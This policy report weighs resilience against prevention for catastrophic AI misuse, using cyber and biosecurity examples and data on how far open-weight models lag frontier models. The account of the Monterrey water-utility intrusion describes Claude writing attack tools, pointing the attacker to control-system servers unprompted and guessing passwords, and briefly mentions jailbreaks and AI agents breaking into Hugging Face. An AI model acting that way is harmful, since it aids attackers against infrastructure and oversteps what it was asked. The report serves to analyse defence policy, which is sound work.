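# Resilience and prevention as strategies against catastrophic misuse of AI

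## What do resilience and prevention mean when AI is misused?

Resilience and prevention are two strategies for limiting the harm that people could do with artificial intelligence. Prevention controls which AI capabilities developers build and who may use them. Resilience strengthens systems outside the AI, such as computer networks, hospitals and water supplies, so that an attacker who already has a capable AI system achieves less with it. Both strategies address catastrophic misuse, which is the deliberate use of AI to cause thousands of deaths or more, or to deprive people of essential services for a long time. The two compete for money and political attention, and people who debate how to divide these resources do not always define the terms in the same way.

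### An AI-assisted intrusion, step by step

In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. The attacker did much of the technical work with two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files in late February. *AI in the Breach*, an account by Dragos, a company that specialises in protecting industrial equipment, is based on more than 350 of those files.

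The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and rewrite them when they failed. One script had 17,000 lines and 49 modules and used publicly available techniques. During a general survey of the internal network, Claude flagged a server that linked the offices to the utility's operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical machinery. The attacker had not asked for such a target. A single password protected the server's login page, so Claude compiled lists of likely passwords from vendor documentation and details about the victim, and tried them. Two rounds of automated guessing failed, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

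In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the path from an AI system to the damage it contributes to into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. They call measures at the first two steps capability-modifying and measures at the last three adaptation. The three types of adaptation are avoidance for use, defence for initial harm and remedy for impact. The Monterrey intrusion can serve as an example.

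*Development.* Anthropic and OpenAI trained models that can write and debug intrusion tools. A developer could choose not to build that ability, or train a model to refuse requests for such tools and to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a refusal. Any refusal training the two companies had done did not stop this attacker.

*Diffusion.* The companies then sold access to their models. A developer can release a model to a few customers first, keep it on its own servers, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who break its terms. These measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), then run and modify them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) points out that such models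 run without any company's oversight. If the Monterrey attacker had used an equally capable open-weight model, no company could have cut off access by closing an account.

Avoidance makes a harmful use harder to attempt, or less worthwhile. A government can threaten punishment, and whoever owns another resource the attacker needs can withhold it. For attacks on infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements on tracking and prosecuting attackers, along with better detection of intruders. Punishment looks weak here because Dragos could not connect the Monterrey attacker to any group it had tracked before, and an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear prosecution.

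*Initial harm.* Defence assumes that an attempt will be made and tries to make it fail. The initial harm depends on the danger being traced, so the framework allows the same event to be mapped in more than one way. If the danger is the theft of government records, defence failed in Monterrey and the harm occurred. If the danger is sabotage of the water supply, the initial harm would have been access to the controls, which was prevented by a password that happened not to be on the lists. That is a weak defence, and the outcome is little evidence of how the next utility would fare.

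*Impact.* Remedy limits the damage that follows an initial harm. If the attacker had reached the controls and shut the system down, the damage would have depended on how long people went without water. Bernardi and colleagues list remedies for infrastructure, including duplicate equipment, backup power for hospitals, compensation, and rehearsed plans for rapid repair, but the intrusion didn't test any of them.

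Dragos stresses that the models contributed no new technique for attacking industrial equipment, and that it has not seen AI systems attack such equipment on their own. The models cut the time the attacker needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours, and drew the attacker's attention to industrial equipment it might otherwise have ignored.

### Flaws, fixes and the offence–defence balance

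Much of the argument about resilience comes from software security and borrows its terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider can abuse. An exploit is a working method of abusing it, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. The exposure window is the time between when an attack becomes usable and when the defence against it is in place. It can stay open on an unpatched machine long after the patch is released.

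An attacker does not always need a vulnerability in this strict sense. The password guessing in Monterrey would have worked on flawless software if the utility had left a default password in place. People in the field therefore also speak of hardening, which means changing a system in advance so that attacks succeed less often or do less damage. Hardening includes installing patches, replacing default passwords, and separating the office network from the pumps.

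The offence–defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given domain. Analysts often measure it by what each side must spend to prevail. If a hundred dollars of protection can cancel an extra thousand dollars of attack, the balance favours defence. AI complicates the measurement because the same capability serves both sides. A model that finds vulnerabilities helps both engineers who patch them and intruders who exploit them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the framework's authors, concedes that it is hard to tell which side gains more. The answer may differ by domain. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a biosecurity report from Harvard's Belfer Center, judge that biology favours offence because pathogens copy themselves, while defence against them is diffuse, expensive and slow to start.

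### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

The causal chain sorts measures by where they interrupt an attack. Another scheme sorts resilience measures into four functions. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe before it arrives, absorption keeps critical services going during the shock, recovery restores normal working afterwards, and adaptation changes the system to make it less vulnerable to the next shock.

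| Function | Example against a cyberattack | Example against a biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | A second proof of identity at login, so that a guessed password is not enough | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
| Absorb | Cutting off infected parts of a network while backup systems carry the critical work | Early-detection networks, contact tracing and quarantine |
| Recover | Rebuilding computers from backups kept offline, without paying a ransom | Stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics |
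| Adapt | Reporting incidents to a qualified body, which passes on the lessons | Stronger international rules on biosecurity |

The four functions overlap. A vaccine stockpile helps a country recover from an attack, and it also helps absorb the harm if health workers use it early enough. The functions also do not match the three types of adaptation one for one. Resistance covers both avoidance and defence, while absorption and recovery mostly fall under remedy. The fourth function has no counterpart because it concerns the next attack, and the causal chain describes only one.

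The two schemes also use the same words differently. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for every measure outside the AI model, and "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep finding and applying such measures. In the four-function scheme, adaptation is one part of resilience.

### Where prevention stops

Checks on DNA orders show how unsettled the boundary is. Laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to the customer's sequence. A virus is essentially a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, so anyone who wanted to turn a computer design into a working virus would need that code in physical form. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes synthesis screening, in which the provider examines both the sequence and the customer and can stop a dangerous order before it ships.

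Under the definitions of Bernardi and colleagues, screening is a form of adaptation called avoidance, because it withholds something an attacker needs without changing the AI. A policy brief from the Belfer Center (2025) also treats screening as resilience, listing it first among three proposals to strengthen America's resilience to biological threats. The report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, which the same centre published in August 2026, classes screening as prevention and covers it in the same chapter as rules for AI models. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), summarising the views of a group of experts, avoided the choice by listing four layers: safeguards on AI models, screening and other checks in the supply chain, monitoring and incident response, and preparedness for when prevention fails.

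The 2026 Belfer report uses "resilience" in both a wide and a narrow sense. In its title, the word covers a whole strategy of prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and long-term resilience. In the chapter on long-term resilience, it means only the ability to reduce the harmful effects of an incident and recover quickly.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use the wide sense because they think resilience can help deter attacks. Deterrence traditionally works by denial, which keeps an adversary from getting a weapon or achieving anything with it, or by punishment. They consider both insufficient in biology, where investigators may take a long time to establish who was responsible and the culprit may be a small group with no territory to threaten. If a country limits the damage of an attack and recovers fast, they argue, the attack becomes less attractive even when nobody can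 be punished for it. On this view, preparations for the last step of the causal chain also discourage the step of use. The argument is plausible for an attacker who wants a strategic result and knows about the preparations, but weaker for one who would count a few hundred deaths as success.

This report uses "resilience" in a sense between the wide and the narrow one. It covers every measure outside the AI model that reduces the harm done at a given level of access to a capability, whether by blocking attacks, absorbing them or recovering from them. "Prevention" covers only measures that act on which AI capabilities developers build and who can use them. We can classify most measures by asking whether they would still help if the attacker already had the AI system with every refusal removed. Synthesis screening would still help, so it counts as resilience. So do laws against misuse, although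 police would naturally call them preventive. Training a model to refuse and closing an account would not help, so both are prevention.

Many practitioners use these terms differently. Dragos concludes from Monterrey that "prevention-only" security is becoming less effective, but by prevention it means firewalls, passwords and patches, as opposed to watching the network and responding to intruders. Under the definitions above, all of these measures are resilience. Dragos is therefore arguing about the balance among resilience measures, and its conclusion is not evidence against controls on AI models.

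Part of the dispute between the two camps comes from these different senses. Someone who says resilience cannot protect a population from an engineered virus may be thinking of hospitals and vaccines after the virus is released, while someone who says it can may be counting on screening to stop the DNA order. These two people could agree about the merits of every measure. Even if they agreed on definitions, the camps would still disagree about how long controls on AI can hold and how much measures outside the model can achieve.

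### Two older versions of the distinction

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew a similar contrast between anticipation and resilience, with chemicals and nuclear power in mind. Anticipation means trying to stop harm before it occurs, and resilience means learning from harm and recovering from it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that the two strategies have different requirements. Anticipation requires people to know what will go wrong, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making matters worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it needs large reserves that people can use for any purpose, such as wealth, knowledge and organisational capacity.

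Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better choice. In his view, a society becomes safer by learning from many small trials and errors, and a regulator who forbids the trials prevents that learning. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that the examples in Wildavsky's book favour anticipation only where people can predict the change well and know what to do about it.

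In a respectful but quite critical review, Short objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society and paid little attention to who suffers from the errors. Short thought some of the progress that Wildavsky credited to trial and error came from governments monitoring public health, which is anticipation. And backups protect a system only if they do not fail together with the part they replace. Still, Short agreed with Wildavsky about biotechnology, where he thought large-scale advances were probably impossible to prevent.

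Wildavsky's case for resilience should be applied to AI misuse with caution, for two reasons. First, it relies on learning from errors that a society can tolerate, and the first error in a catastrophe may kill thousands of people. Wildavsky himself agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Second, he classified measures by how much foresight they require, while the AI debate classifies them by whether they act on the model. Synthesis screening targets a danger that somebody has foreseen, so it counts as resilience in the AI debate but as anticipation in Wildavsky's terms. His arguments support general reserves, such as spare hospital capacity, much better than they support screening.

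Bernardi and colleagues draw a closer parallel with climate policy. Mitigation reduces net carbon dioxide emissions and so tackles the risk at its source, as controls on AI capabilities do. Adaptation reduces the harm from the warming that still happens. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives flood defences and changing crops as examples. It also cites road safety as a precedent. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles until around 1970, then began to fall even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all contributed to the fall.

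Neither floods nor smoking involves an opponent who can study the defenses, whereas an attacker who finds one utility well defended can look for a weaker one. AI may also leave less time to respond. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also worry that readers will take their paper as a call to neglect controls on AI capabilities, which they still consider crucial. How far defenders can rely on those controls depends on what the controls are meant to do. Nonproliferation, the most ambitious form of prevention, aims to keep a capability from attackers indefinitely. A more limited form aims only to delay its spread while defenders prepare, and much of the case for resilience rests on the claim that prevention can achieve no more than delay.

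## How long can dangerous AI capabilities be kept from attackers?

Advocates of nonproliferation think prevention can do more than buy time. They want governments to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists indefinitely, and to treat those capabilities like the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang make this case in detail in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

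### The case for lasting denial

States can deter one another because each has something to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what terrorists can do because they are less predictable. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members had limited expertise but made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group could do far more damage with an AI system to guide it through designing and spreading a pathogen.

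Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that defenders could keep up. Like Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, they think attackers have the advantage in biology, and they think this is also true of essential infrastructure. Operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave software unpatched for years or decades because the equipment has to run without interruption, the software's developer has gone out of business, or other machines depend on the old version. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the operator has missed. They make an exception for software that is updated frequently, such as the Chrome browser. As a general rule, they think a technology with both civilian and military uses should spread freely if it favours defenders, and that governments should restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

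Compute security, one of three proposed kinds of control, means knowing where advanced AI chips are and preventing smuggling. Chips are suitable to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and because the computing power used for a model strongly predicts its performance. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a strong record of compliance might be exempt if they reported every resale or relocation. Inspectors and tamper-evident cameras would check that the chips stayed where the owner had declared them. The chips could also use signal delays to determine which country they were in, and shut down if it was the wrong one.

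Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to have enough information security to protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) from terrorist groups and disloyal employees, but they consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. They worry more about developers who publish weights voluntarily, and propose an international ban on releasing any model that matches an expert virologist.

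AI security covers refusal training, filters on what users ask and what models answer, identity checks on customers, and mandatory government tests of these safeguards. A virologist with a legitimate reason could still get access after being verified.

None of these controls has to be perfect, because an attacker who gets past one meets the next. Hendrycks and colleagues credit similar export controls with helping to make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare. They also argue that China could cooperate. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on weapons controls because each side wanted to protect itself, and neither the United States nor China gains anything if terrorists acquire an AI virologist.

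Irreversibility is the argument's strongest point. A government can lift an unnecessary restriction on a model later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. People who are unsure whether a model is dangerous therefore have a reason to wait before releasing its weights, even if they don't accept the rest of the programme.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Soon after the paper appeared, the policy researcher Helen Toner replied with *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that societies cannot reliably stop them today. But she rejects lasting nonproliferation as the answer.

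Her reply depends on two costs. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once a developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A policy that targets the frontier moves with the best models, so a regulator can concentrate on a few very expensive projects. Other policies target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, which doesn't become less dangerous when better models appear.

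Suppose, for illustration, that training a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million at first, and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it costs about $1.2 million, which many more organisations can afford. If one of them publishes the model's weights, everyone else can get the capability without paying for training.

Toner thinks the nuclear analogy breaks down here. She imagines a world in which building a bomb takes less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. At first inspectors could watch the large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but she thinks AI has. She estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing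 cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the interval at a year or less.

Toner's argument still leaves a role for some nonproliferation measures. Chip export controls can limit how many organisations build the huge clusters that frontier training requires, even though they cannot stop someone from assembling eight processors in a basement. She also specifies that she is discussing misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

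Advocates of prevention could reply that falling costs make a capability available to more developers, but it reaches the general public only if one of them releases it, which an agreement could forbid. An effective ban on publishing the weights of models with a virologist's skills would force terrorists to steal a model or train one. The ban would probably last longer than today's voluntary arrangements, but it would need the consent of every government with a capable developer, and falling costs would keep increasing the number of such governments.

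Toner proposes instead using the limited time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. She calls this period an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer gets longer if developers delay a capability's spread or forecasters warn of it earlier. When she wrote, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for helping novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do so.

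### Measuring the buffer

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the months between the release of the best open-weight model and that of a closed model with a similar score. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) applied this method to Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. The gap since January 2026 averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

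General ability is only a rough guide to misuse, so figures for cyberattacks are more useful here. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first such figures in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and on long attacks carried out from beginning to end on simulated corporate networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of February on the short tasks. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from the previous November.

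Two other groups have measured the lag on cyber tasks. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives the most recent measurement, which is of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Source and date | What the testers compared | Lag of open-weight models |
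|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

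AISI's two readings suggest that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's October figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap then widened.

The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would inflate their scores. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot train for, and found the gap almost twice as large on the private ones. AISI, however, made no special effort to get the best performance out of open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers probably get a downloadable equivalent of a frontier model between four months and a year after the original appears. This delay is best measured for cyber capabilities, and the cyber figures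 cannot be used to estimate how long it is in biology.

Competition between closed developers can further shorten the time before attackers get dangerous capabilities. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and sold access to it. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. GPT-5.5 was still a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor and ban users. But Anthropic could not control who got similar capabilities from a competitor by restricting its own model.

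Price also matters, because an attacker with a slightly weaker but cheaper model can afford many more attempts. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The evaluation company Vals found a bigger price gap in November 2026, when it had models try to break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a story in Wired, reports that an OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek. A tester at the security company XBOW told CyberScoop that cheap models given extra time now sometimes outperform the big frontier models. The tester said this did not happen six months earlier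 because the cheap models lost track during long tasks.

### What restriction still withholds

Open-weight models are closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3. In those figures, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both on a test of developing exploits for real ones.

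Exploit development was also one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the launch of Mythos Preview, according to its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Anthropic has an interest in describing its own product as dangerously powerful, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development.

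In October 2026, the security company Hacktron compared frontier and open models more directly by measuring how long they took to adapt an exploit. The exploit used a serious flaw that researchers had disclosed in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web. An exploit written for one PHP system rarely works on another, so an attacker has to adapt it to each target. Frontier models succeeded within hours, but none of the open models tested did. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

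Hacktron is a vendor and tested only one exploit, so its result needs other evidence to support it. Later attacks provide some. Attempts to use the flaw were widespread, but confirmed break-ins were much rarer, and the cloud security company Wiz saw no complete, successful attack in its own data. Patching alone cannot explain this, because nearly half of the organisations originally affected were still vulnerable a week after disclosure. The difficulty of adapting the exploit is a plausible reason, although one campaign did take over 24 firewalls, including two at an organisation affiliated with the US government. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also supports the wider claim that a gap exists, having judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

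By contrast, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Both results could hold if open-weight models can produce some kinds of exploit but not yet others. In that case, restriction withholds AI help with the hardest steps for a matter of months, which is useful against attackers who cannot do those steps themselves.

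In December, AISI tested AI models on a small but well-defended simulated network, without deliberately building in a route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Real organisations with security staff may therefore do better. Still, if open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, defenders will have until some point in 2027 to prepare before anyone can download a model with this ability.

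These comparisons all treat capability as something a model has by itself. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that it belongs to the whole system, including the software that gives the model tools and checks its work. They placed nine flaws in a test program, and a system built around a very small model found all nine. When they removed the components that people had made by hand, the model found none that a crash could confirm, and cited the right line of code for only two. The result comes from one test program, but larger studies they cite are consistent with it. On one set of 89 tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the software around it.

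This could shorten the buffer, because someone who writes better supporting software can make a model more dangerous months after its weights became public. Restricting access to newer models won't prevent that. Toner lists this possibility as one way her own strategy could fail. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting models is necessary but insufficient.

They also doubt that governments can tell when a restriction is worth imposing. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the order followed a jailbreak that got a model to look for and fix flaws in a specific codebase. It responded that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. There was no agreed way to measure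 how much capability the jailbreak had added. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI tested the safeguards and judged them very strong.

Common tests can also exaggerate the danger. In another experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an automated judge scored 40% of jailbreak attempts against Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a human reader found nothing in the answers that would help someone cause harm. The same reader found usable harmful content in 45.8% of attempts against GPT-4o. Only one person read the answers, but three automated graders also found that GPT-4o gave harmful answers far more often than Claude Sonnet 4. The graders used a more lenient published scale that also counts partial compliance.

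### How far would governments have to go?

If capabilities leak within months, a government that wants to hold them back for longer has to control more people and more activities. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examine this prospect in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it has three features. It restricts an activity because of expected harm that no one has yet demonstrated. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be.

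The June suspension had the first two features, since it came before any known catastrophe and the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers. It is debatable whether it had the third. Export controls are an established power, but officials used them quickly and without a public process.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation measures for AI to escalate. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable because a nuclear weapon is hard to build without enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck in AI. A government serious about nonproliferation would have to license each release and restrict open-weight models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones. They ask whether it would also restrict the movement of researchers between countries. AI will not be the last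 digital technology with dangerous uses, so they fear that a response to one risk would become a permanent power over what people may build and publish.

Hendrycks and colleagues have already answered some of these questions. They favour making developers liable for harm over licensing them, and they do not try to stop rival superpowers from having capable models. But they want to ban some open-weight releases and track advanced chips, which is a lot of control by Kapoor and Narayanan's standard.

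The historical examples in the essay are less alarming than the prediction, and in two of them the controls shrank. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a version limited to people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, until court rulings and executive decisions reversed the policy. A better precedent for Kapoor and Narayanan is the surveillance powers the FBI gained after terrorists took up dynamite, which they note the public came to accept.

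They also call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. The proposal has three layers of control, but if somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, filters, identity checks and guarded data centres immediately no longer keep that capability from attackers. Only control over chips still helps somewhat, by limiting how many copies an attacker can run.

The journalist Derek Thompson takes the opposing view in an essay that Kapoor and Narayanan quote and answer. He agrees with them that AI has so far changed the economy about as slowly as earlier technologies did, but he thinks AI is abnormal on safety because its dangerous abilities emerge in ways that even its developers do not foresee. He can understand a plan that treats AI as abnormal and so requires "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products". Kapoor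 and Narayanan take him to support such restrictions, but complain that he is vague about their form.

Thompson's point about surprise is also a problem for Toner. An adaptation buffer is useful only if defenders know what they are preparing for, and they start late when a capability surprises even its developer. Thompson's point also weakens the demand for demonstrated harm, because the demonstration could be a catastrophe that kills thousands of people. But unpredictability does not make a restriction last longer. It most directly supports careful testing before a model is released, and Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary testing of that kind as a fairly mild intervention.

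### Delay, and time to use it

The two camps are much closer on delay than their public arguments suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Toner wants new frontier models to stay private at first, with open equivalents following months or years later. Many advocates of nonproliferation tell her, when pressed, that they want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can adapt. She considers Hendrycks and colleagues an exception because they explicitly aim to prevent misuse indefinitely.

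Even Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Two weeks is very little time to repair anything outside the model, and governments have done little to extend it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models and, so far, no open ones.

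Delay also hurts defenders, who cannot use whatever the developer withholds. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Project Glasswing gives chosen defenders early access, which is meant to reduce this harm.

Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, but her examples illustrate the work that has to fit into the buffer. Operators of essential services would need help to rework their security. Software companies would build new AI capabilities into defensive products before attackers could obtain them, and health agencies would stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Most of these projects take longer than four to seven months. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, told The Next Web that a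 hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. A hospital that starts preparing only when a dangerous model appears will probably not be ready by the time attackers can download one. For the slowest defenders, an early forecast may therefore be worth more than a few extra weeks of restriction.

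## Why might many ordinary defenders outweigh a few capable attackers?

A hospital that cannot rework its own security in a few months may still benefit from other people's work. If a software company finds and repairs a flaw in the system that holds the hospital's patient records, the hospital only has to install the update. Some advocates of resilience generalize from cases like this. They argue that attackers will get capable AI sooner or later, but so will everyone else, a much larger group.

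Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the position its best-known name, defensive acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the critics of nonproliferation, set out their own version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Written out as a list, the argument goes like this:

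1. Defenders outnumber attackers, and between them they have more money and computing power.
2. Defenders can examine their own systems from the inside, while attackers usually have to work from the outside.
3. Once one defender has a fix, the others can copy it at almost no cost.
4. Defenders can stack several layers of protection, and an attacker has to get through all of them.
5. Therefore, if both sides receive the same AI, defenders gain more from it.

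Each essay gives only part of the list. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on inspection and layers, and Buterin relies mostly on defences that anyone can copy. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, the cybersecurity researcher Andrew Lohn (2025) lists nine asymmetries that favour defenders, including superior numbers and layers, and nine that favour attackers, so the count doesn't show which side has the advantage.

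### Defensive acceleration

Buterin thinks people who fund and build technology should speed up whatever makes defence easier, and prefer defensive technologies that don't give more power to a central authority. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), gives the full name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means advancing some technologies ahead of others. His examples of defensive technologies include air filters, cheap disease tests, open-source vaccines, and phones with a separate chip that keeps secrets safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the phone.

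The follow-up describes a fictional pandemic in 2042. Air filters already slow the virus, and pocket air testers can detect it a day after scientists sequence it. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak. The story proves nothing about real epidemics, but it shows the kind of defence Buterin has in mind, which works without anyone giving orders and even if 40% of people ignore the advice.

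Part of Buterin's case is political. He argues that a society where attack is easy lives with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking charge as its protector and never giving up the role. The protector can also be wrong, and Buterin points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. So he would have a reason to want defence spread among many people even if a central authority could provide it more efficiently. Readers who trust governments more than he does will give that reason less weight.

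His best evidence comes from his own industry, cryptocurrency. Anyone who can break into the right digital wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, and although thieves have taken a lot, most of the money has stayed safe for over a decade. This shows good defence is possible against strongly motivated attackers. But a wallet is a small system whose owner bears the loss from any carelessness, while a water utility runs a lot of old equipment and its customers suffer if it fails.

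### Finding flaws before attackers do

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that refusal training has a weakness, which is that a model may see only one innocent-looking step of an attack. An attacker who wants to trick an employee of a large company into giving away a password might gather personal details from social media, pick a likely victim, write a convincing email, and log in with whatever the victim types. A model asked to write the email can't distinguish marketing from fraud. The company's mail filter, the warning in the victim's browser and the victim's training all deal with the assembled attack. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the main defences belong at this stage and that AI can strengthen them.

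Narayanan and Kapoor cite automated bug-finding as a precedent. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash, since a crash often points to a flaw. Google added language models to the fuzzers it uses on open-source software, and they say Google now finds potential flaws more effectively. Attackers can run fuzzers too, but a program's developers can test it before release and fix the flaws they find. Developers' inside knowledge gives them less of an advantage with open-source software, because attackers can also read the code.

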